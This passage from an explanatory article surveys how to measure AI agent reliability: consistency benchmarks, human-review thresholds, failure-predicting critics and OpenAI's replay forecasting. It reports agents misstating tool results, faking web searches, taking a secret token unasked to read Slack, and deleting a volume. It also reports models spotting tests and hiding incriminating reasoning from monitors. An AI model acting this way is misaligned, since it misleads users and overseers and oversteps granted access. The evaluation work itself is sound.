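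Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy. Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination with AUC, the same metric researchers used for the sepsis model.

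The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

The experiment covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They worked on 165 general tasks from GAIA, such as finding information on the web and in files, and on 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The original τ-bench set had 50 airline tasks, but the experiment left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Leaving them out made the agents look more predictable, because an agent that confidently gives a correct answer seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A company that writes its own test set could misjudge its agent in the same way if the answer key has errors.

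Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Most handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their own successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

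The scoring may account for part of the slow progress. Most models were already close to the maximum for tool failures and format changes, so two of the three robustness scores had little room to rise. A better model can also get a lower consistency score. If a model goes from always failing a task to solving it in half of its runs, its score for that task falls from 1 to 0, even though it has become more capable. This might help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Either way, a company that switches to a more accurate model can't assume that the new model will also be more consistent.

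The runs differed even though the researchers had turned off random word choice wherever a model allowed it. Small differences in how servers process a request can change the result. A company that leaves the randomness on may see more variation.

Recent models broke fewer safety rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is also the furniture shop's worry. But the test had only 26 tasks, each run five times, so an agent with no serious violations in the test could still commit them in up to 2.3% of runs, or up to 11% if repeated runs of a task always ended the same way.

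### Easy questions, answered consistently

Even on simple questions, models can score well on single tries but lower when they must be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar questions. One question was how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on all four tries within a group.

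That is roughly what scattered errors would produce. If a model answers each question correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right in

0.97^4 ≈ 0.89

of the groups. The best five models also got at least one answer right in every group, so there was no kind of question that they always failed. They look more like agent B than agent A, although a model that always failed one particular version of a question could produce similar totals.

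Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a leading model's failure would be surprising, so the error rates don't apply to easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. If the furniture shop lets customers send photographs of broken chair legs, it should test those emails separately and run each one several times.

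### How READY works

A company can often tolerate an unreliable agent if a person checks the right cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the agent and its reviewers as one system. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The researchers work mainly at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations for AI.

The team first chooses a workflow, defines success and sets a reliability target. In the published example, agents audit hospital records. In one case, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence. The main comparison uses a target of 76% correct.

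Next, the agent works through 375 cases alone, and the team compares possible rules for human review. Each rule sets a confidence level below which a case goes to a person. Because the review comes after the agent has finished, the team can try every cut-off on the same saved runs. The reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. If every review costs the same, the cheapest rule is the one that sends the fewest cases to people and still meets the target. Chatrath and colleagues added a margin of five percentage points, because a rule chosen for doing well on one set of cases will usually do slightly worse on another.

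Finally, the team freezes the rule and applies it to 375 cases not used earlier. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability is at least 76%. If the system fails, the team can't adjust the cut-off and try again on the same cases.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems, and 15 qualified. The last column in this selection shows the minimum share of reviewed cases that people must get right for the system to qualify.

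| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to a person | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Reviewer success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Did not qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human work. Its confidence is less useful for spotting its wrong answers, so a rule based on confidence has to send more cases to people. GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy on its own but failed because its estimate was barely above the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and the only cut-off that met the target on the first 375 cases sent every case to human review, so it qualified without doing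 any work unsupervised.

Comparing systems at a single reliability target can mislead, because a system with few usable confidence cut-offs may have to exceed the target. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate on their own, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. But Qwen sent 61.9% of cases to people, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable cut-off gave far more reliability than the target required.

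A 76% target would also be useless for refunds. By the rule of three, the furniture shop would need about 3,000 held-out cases with no failures to show that at least 99.9% of tasks go right. In the hospital example, each system ran only once per case, so the results can't show whether a system behaves like agent A or agent B. A thorough pilot would combine READY's review rules with the repeated runs that Rabanser and colleagues recommend.

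### The reviewer in READY doesn't get tired

READY does not model reviewers whose attention declines. Nobody reviewed the cases in the hospital example, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of them right, whether they had seen ten cases that day or 200. They repeated the calculation with other fixed rates. At 80%, the average share of cases sent to people across a range of targets rose from 53% to 76%, and no system that did any work unsupervised could meet a target above 77.5%.

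The assumption matters because if reviewers approved everything, Sonnet 5 would be back to roughly the 72.5% it reaches on its own, which is below the target. The company would still be paying people to review three cases in ten.

The company can compare the numbers in the table's last column with its reviewers' success rate on planted cases. If that rate fell from 90% to 75%, Sonnet 5 would still qualify, but GPT-5.4 would not.

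Sending people only the doubtful cases may also help keep them alert. If Sonnet 5 was about as accurate on the held-out cases as on the first 375, it was wrong on a little over half of the cases it sent to people. Errors would then be far more common than dangerous commands are among Claude Code's approval prompts. READY doesn't test whether this would offset fatigue.

### Do rankings hold when the tasks change?

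Both approaches assume that the test tasks resemble the real ones. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by IBM researchers, argues that a test should be judged by whether its ranking of agents stays the same on other tasks. The paper calls this predictive validity, a term that usually means how well a test result forecasts behaviour in real use. In this proposal, however, both rankings come from tests.

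Their main evidence is a competition to build agents for industrial maintenance, which Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. All teams had to use the same language model. They improved the agent's planning in one track and the code that carried out a plan in the other. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organizers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios about unfamiliar kinds of equipment.

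| Track | Teams compared | Average public score | Average hidden score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.5 | 53.2 | −0.13 |

A correlation of 1 means the teams kept the same order, and 0 means the public order did not predict the hidden one. In planning, scores dropped but the order stayed fairly similar. In execution, the average score hardly changed, but the public leader fell from 73 to 45 and two lower-placed teams rose from 45 to 64.

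Chance, rather than the change of equipment, may explain these results. With only 11 scenarios, each one moves a score by about nine points. A team whose true success rate was 55% could easily score from 40 to 70 by luck, so the order might have changed even on familiar equipment. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution result, which it treats as only suggestive. Choosing each team's best public entry also favours lucky entries, which could explain part of the drop in planning scores.

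The position paper has clearer evidence that an agent's own success rate depends on the task. On a benchmark for predicting machine faults, the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors. When testers rewrote requests in the vaguer style of a machine operator, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. The furniture shop's customers probably write more like those operators than like test designers.

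*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports more favourable results for rankings. Across eight benchmarks, predicted and actual rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. Score predictions were less dependable, explaining 90% of the variation between agents in the best case but 65% when the software around the model changed. The study used established benchmarks, so it doesn't show that rankings would hold with live customers.

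A ranking can help the shop choose between two agents, but it isn't enough to decide whether to release the better one. The shop also has to know whether that agent will send five or fifty wrong refunds a day.

### An accurate warning can still do harm

The shop might add a second model, a critic, that monitors the agent and intervenes when it predicts a failure. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes such a critic, built at the software company Writer. In offline tests, it was very good at telling runs that would fail from runs that would succeed, with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, it either undid the agent's last action and let the agent retry, or added a warning.

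On 100 question-answering tasks, the critic left one model, GLM-4.7, no better off at best. Another, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% correct to about 38%. The critic had rescued some runs that were going wrong, but it had spoiled many more that were going well. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

where p is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, r is the share of those failures that the critic rescues, and d is the share of successes that it spoils. Nearly all the damage came in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer and gave it up after the critic stepped in. Perfect predictions would have raised success by only about four to eight points, because the agents often failed to recover even when the critic was right.

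Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the critic. They tried this on simulated household chores. In a 50-task pilot, a small model called Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, the critic rescued 12% of its failures, and it spoiled 56% of its successes. The formula gives

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045,

an expected gain of 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the most successful version of the critic gained 2.8 points. The pilot therefore got the direction right. Its estimate of how often the model succeeded alone was much worse, at 10.7% compared with 5.8% on the full set. Vasudev and colleagues also warn that a pilot on one kind of task probably won't predict the effect on another.

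A critic can help much less when an agent rarely fails. The furniture shop's agent sends a wrong refund once in 2,000 tasks. A critic that prevented every wrong refund would still do more harm than good if it spoiled more than about one in 2,000 of the tasks that were going well. This assumes all failures are equally bad, though. A critic that holds suspicious deletions until a person has looked at them may be worth having even if it delays many harmless ones.

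### None of the tests has a production record

None of these studies compares its scores with incidents in production. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to fewer incidents or false alarms, or to how often operators override an agent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum reliability scores for leaving a pilot, but their evidence comes from two benchmarks. They didn't score the failed products they cite, such as Replit's assistant. The held-out cases in READY came from the same collection as the cases used to choose the review rule. Chatrath and colleagues leave monitoring after release to future work.

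A company with many agents could make the comparison itself by recording each agent's scores before release, then counting failures per task in a random sample of live transcripts. But companies tend to release only agents that score well. If no low scorers go live, nobody learns whether they would have failed more often, and a good test may look useless because the released agents all have similar scores. To avoid this, the company could give some lower-scoring agents low-risk work.

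The comparison also needs far more tasks than a pilot provides. A company would need to check roughly 90,000 tasks from each agent to distinguish one that fails once in 2,000 tasks from one that fails once in 4,000. The furniture shop handles that many emails in nine days, but reviewing them would take much longer unless software did most of the checking. OpenAI, which has far more traffic, has compared forecasts made before a release with what happened after it.

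## Predicting failure rates from real traffic: OpenAI's deployment simulation

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI now replays old ChatGPT conversations with it and counts how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains this method and compares its forecasts with live traffic after release.

### How the replay works

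1. Software draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and removes names and other identifying details.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removes the current model's reply.
3. The new model writes a reply instead.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and the researchers add any they find to their list.
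5. A language model counts how often each kind on the list occurs. These rates are the forecast.
6. After release, the same model counts again in live conversations.

A shadow deployment also uses real inputs, but it runs alongside live traffic. A team can replay stored conversations with as many versions as it likes.

The final comparison can't reveal errors that the grader makes both before and after release. If the grader misses half of all invented facts, it will miss about half before release and half afterwards, so the two rates will agree even though both are about half the true rate. OpenAI had checked its graders for earlier safety reports, but a good forecast still shows only that the replay predicted the rate the grader would measure.

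### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims about using a tool. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover much of the work that companies give to agents.

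The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes, but its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. It registered the first GPT-5.4 set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the replay and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before looking at the live results. After seeing the results, the team found two errors in the figures it was using for comparison. Both had made the simulation look more accurate than it was, and the paper reports the corrected results.

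The best-known result concerns misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), where each case is one kind of disallowed content at one release. OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54%). Only four of the cases concerned GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the difficult prompts got two.

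The difficult prompts gave six wrong predictions. Three were about extremist content, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without those three comparisons, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the prompts 7 out of 10. But the test did miss a real increase. Extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the test score stayed perfect.

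Nobody can know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

A release decision may also depend on how common a problem will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often problems occur had a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a forecast of five wrong refunds a day at the furniture shop would mean the true number was about 3.3 or 7.5. Half of the forecasts were further off than that, and the largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

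These are some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

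The first row is the most encouraging for a company with agents. Invented tool results became three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the live rate. This problem matters because an agent that invents tool results might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. In the last two rows, the rate rose when it was forecast to fall. The calculator forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method for now.

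The researchers also tried a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better on average. It came closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This pattern is partly automatic, because a forecast of no change must be off by at least that factor for the first group. A company that already has a live agent should therefore check whether a replay predicts failures better than last month's failure rate, which costs nothing extra to use.

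To find the source of the errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the users were the same, so any difference from the live rate had to come from the replay itself. The replay accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this.

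Changes in what users wrote mattered less, but ChatGPT had a very large and varied group of users before and after each release. The furniture shop's move from hand-picked customers to a public inbox is a much bigger change. Even for ChatGPT, rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, so the researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

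### A new fault, and tests that look like tests

The fault in the table's last row, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model typed sums into its browser tool and behaved as if it had searched the web. OpenAI wasn't tracking this at the time. When the researchers later replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, the automated audit found the fault, so the same audit could have found it before release. The new model produced the fault in response to ordinary requests, so the old conversations didn't need to contain it.

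It was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period, and it was fairly common. The audit might do worse with rarer or subtler kinds. An audit of about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misalignment. That rules out any new kind that occurs more than about once in 35,000 replies, but only if the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times.

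Replays also look much less like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, which would make the result too optimistic. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test or was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it.

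| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The ordinary tests were usually recognizable as tests from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The furniture shop's test emails could have the same problem if they all came from "Test Customer" and asked about order 12345.

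The first row shows only that a model can spot a test if someone asks. Far fewer replies mentioned unprompted that the conversation might be a test, though a model might adjust its behaviour without writing down why. The replay averages also come mostly from harmless chats. A replayed conversation in which the model could do something dangerous might look more like a test than a replayed request for a recipe would, and the average wouldn't show that difference.

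### Replaying an agent's work

OpenAI can safely generate chatbot replies in large numbers because they are only text, but an agent might delete a file or send an email during the replay. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to imitate the tools. When the agent tries to read a file or run a command, this model writes the response that the real tool would probably have given.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.5 redid work that GPT-5.4 had done. To make the imitation more realistic, they gave the model imitating the tools the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. That model could also run some commands on the copied code and return the actual result.

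A judge model then compared the real run with the simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. GPT-5.4 both imitated the tools and acted as the judge, so a more capable judge might have noticed more differences.

A simulated response can look realistic and still be wrong. Suppose the furniture shop's agent tries to cancel a delivery after the van has left. The real warehouse system would refuse, but the imitation might confirm the cancellation, which would lead to a very different email to the customer. Comparing the replay's failure rates with the real ones is a better check than judging whether its responses look realistic. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real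 ones, just about within the margin of error.

OpenAI has used these forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast slightly more misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 on internal coding tasks, nearly all of it minor. GPT-5.5 was more likely to treat earlier work as its own, ignore limits on which code it could change, or start making changes when the user had only asked a question.

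In the same card, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.5 would present invented facts as true more often in ordinary chats. It suspected a false alarm caused by removing personal details from the conversations, and planned to investigate. In the newsletter article *GPT 5.5*, thezvi replied that a developer without time to investigate a flawed test has to assume the worst until it has done so. That seems right for a release decision, since otherwise a developer could dismiss any bad forecast as a fault in the replay.

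The newest example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one of Astra's flagged runs, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking, it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though it flagged Astra less often overall. The agent at PocketOS had also searched for a token that nobody had given it.

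The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to plausibly be chance, but part of it could come from the monitor, which judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so Astra may have misbehaved in ways the monitor missed. Highly destructive actions, however, should usually be visible without the reasoning.

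The replay was also less convincing this time. The judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one in 42.6% of cases. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% across several models in the original work. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI published the card on the day it released Astra, before it could compare the forecast with Astra's behavior after release.

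### Rare failures and new attackers

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If each of the furniture shop's 10,000 daily tasks counts as one message, a failure at that rate would occur about every 20 days. For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance of seeing it at all in a million replays is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095.

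Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This would help with failures that old conversations can trigger, but not with those caused by a tool that no past user had.

Past conversations also contain only attacks that people had already tried. A replay of Copilot's logs could not have included the EchoLeak email before Aim Security wrote it. OpenAI's replay stops after one reply, so an attacker can't adapt. In early experiments, simulating more of the conversation didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were for average rates among ChatGPT's users, few of whom were probably trying to steal data.

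### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so the company tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations gave forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, errors of that size would mean forecasts of about 4 or 24 with WildChat and 6 or 18 with the private data. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

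*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting. Replaying these old conversations still produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as in live traffic.

They did much worse on misbehaviour in agents' work, such as false claims about tools or finished tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these categories than for the rest, but an average error of only 3.6-fold across all forms of misalignment. Most of those forms belong to the agent group, so the two figures can't come from the same calculation. The size of the gap is therefore unclear, but short chats are evidently a poor substitute for work with tools.

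WildChat may be more useful for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Both may simply be measuring general quality, since a model that makes fewer ordinary mistakes could do well on each. The result supports using public chats to shortlist models, but not to estimate how often a model will fail in a particular company.

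### What a company with pilot logs could copy

The furniture shop could replay its 500 pilot emails whenever it changed the agent's model or instructions. The old and new versions would face the same emails, so easier customers couldn't explain a difference in their results. This would help catch cases like those in Pan and colleagues' interviews, where a newer model broke a working agent.

The shop would have to restore its order database to the state it was in when each email arrived. Otherwise the agent might read an old complaint about a broken table, find that the customer had already received a refund, and correctly do nothing. OpenAI dealt with the same problem by copying the code as it was at the time. The shop would also need to replace each customer's name and order number with the same invented ones in the emails and the database, because an agent can't look up an order whose number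 is missing.

Before trusting the results, the shop should replay the current agent on its own old emails. If the agent sent 12 wrong refunds in real use and 2 in the replay, the replay is unrealistic in some way. A pilot with no failures has none to compare with the replay, so the shop might have to wait until the agent has been live for a few weeks.

Five hundred emails are also too few to find rare faults reliably. A better source is the messages that customers sent to the shop's human staff before the agent existed. Ten days of the public inbox would supply 100,000, including forwarded threads and messages in Portuguese. A fault that affects 1 in 2,000 tasks should appear about 50 times, though a person or well-tested software would have to find those cases. Few companies have an inbox that large, but even a small one could include messages from customers the pilot team would never have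 picked.

The shop can also copy the practice of writing down a forecast before launch, which most pilots skip. It might predict two to eight wrong refunds a day, then check a random sample of live tasks with the same criteria a month later. One correct forecast could be luck, but after several releases the shop would know how far off its forecasts usually are and could allow for that when deciding whether to release the next version.

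Old emails would contain few attacks written for an agent, because most senders expected a person to read them. The shop could add hostile emails to the replay, where a simulated mailing system would prevent any stolen addresses from being sent out. The result would apply only to those emails.

A simulated tool also can't reliably show what the agent's credentials allow. If PocketOS had replayed enough tasks with a login problem, it might have seen the agent send a command to delete a volume. But the simulated response could have wrongly indicated that Railway required confirmation or that the backups were safe. PocketOS would have needed to run a test deletion with the real token to discover otherwise.
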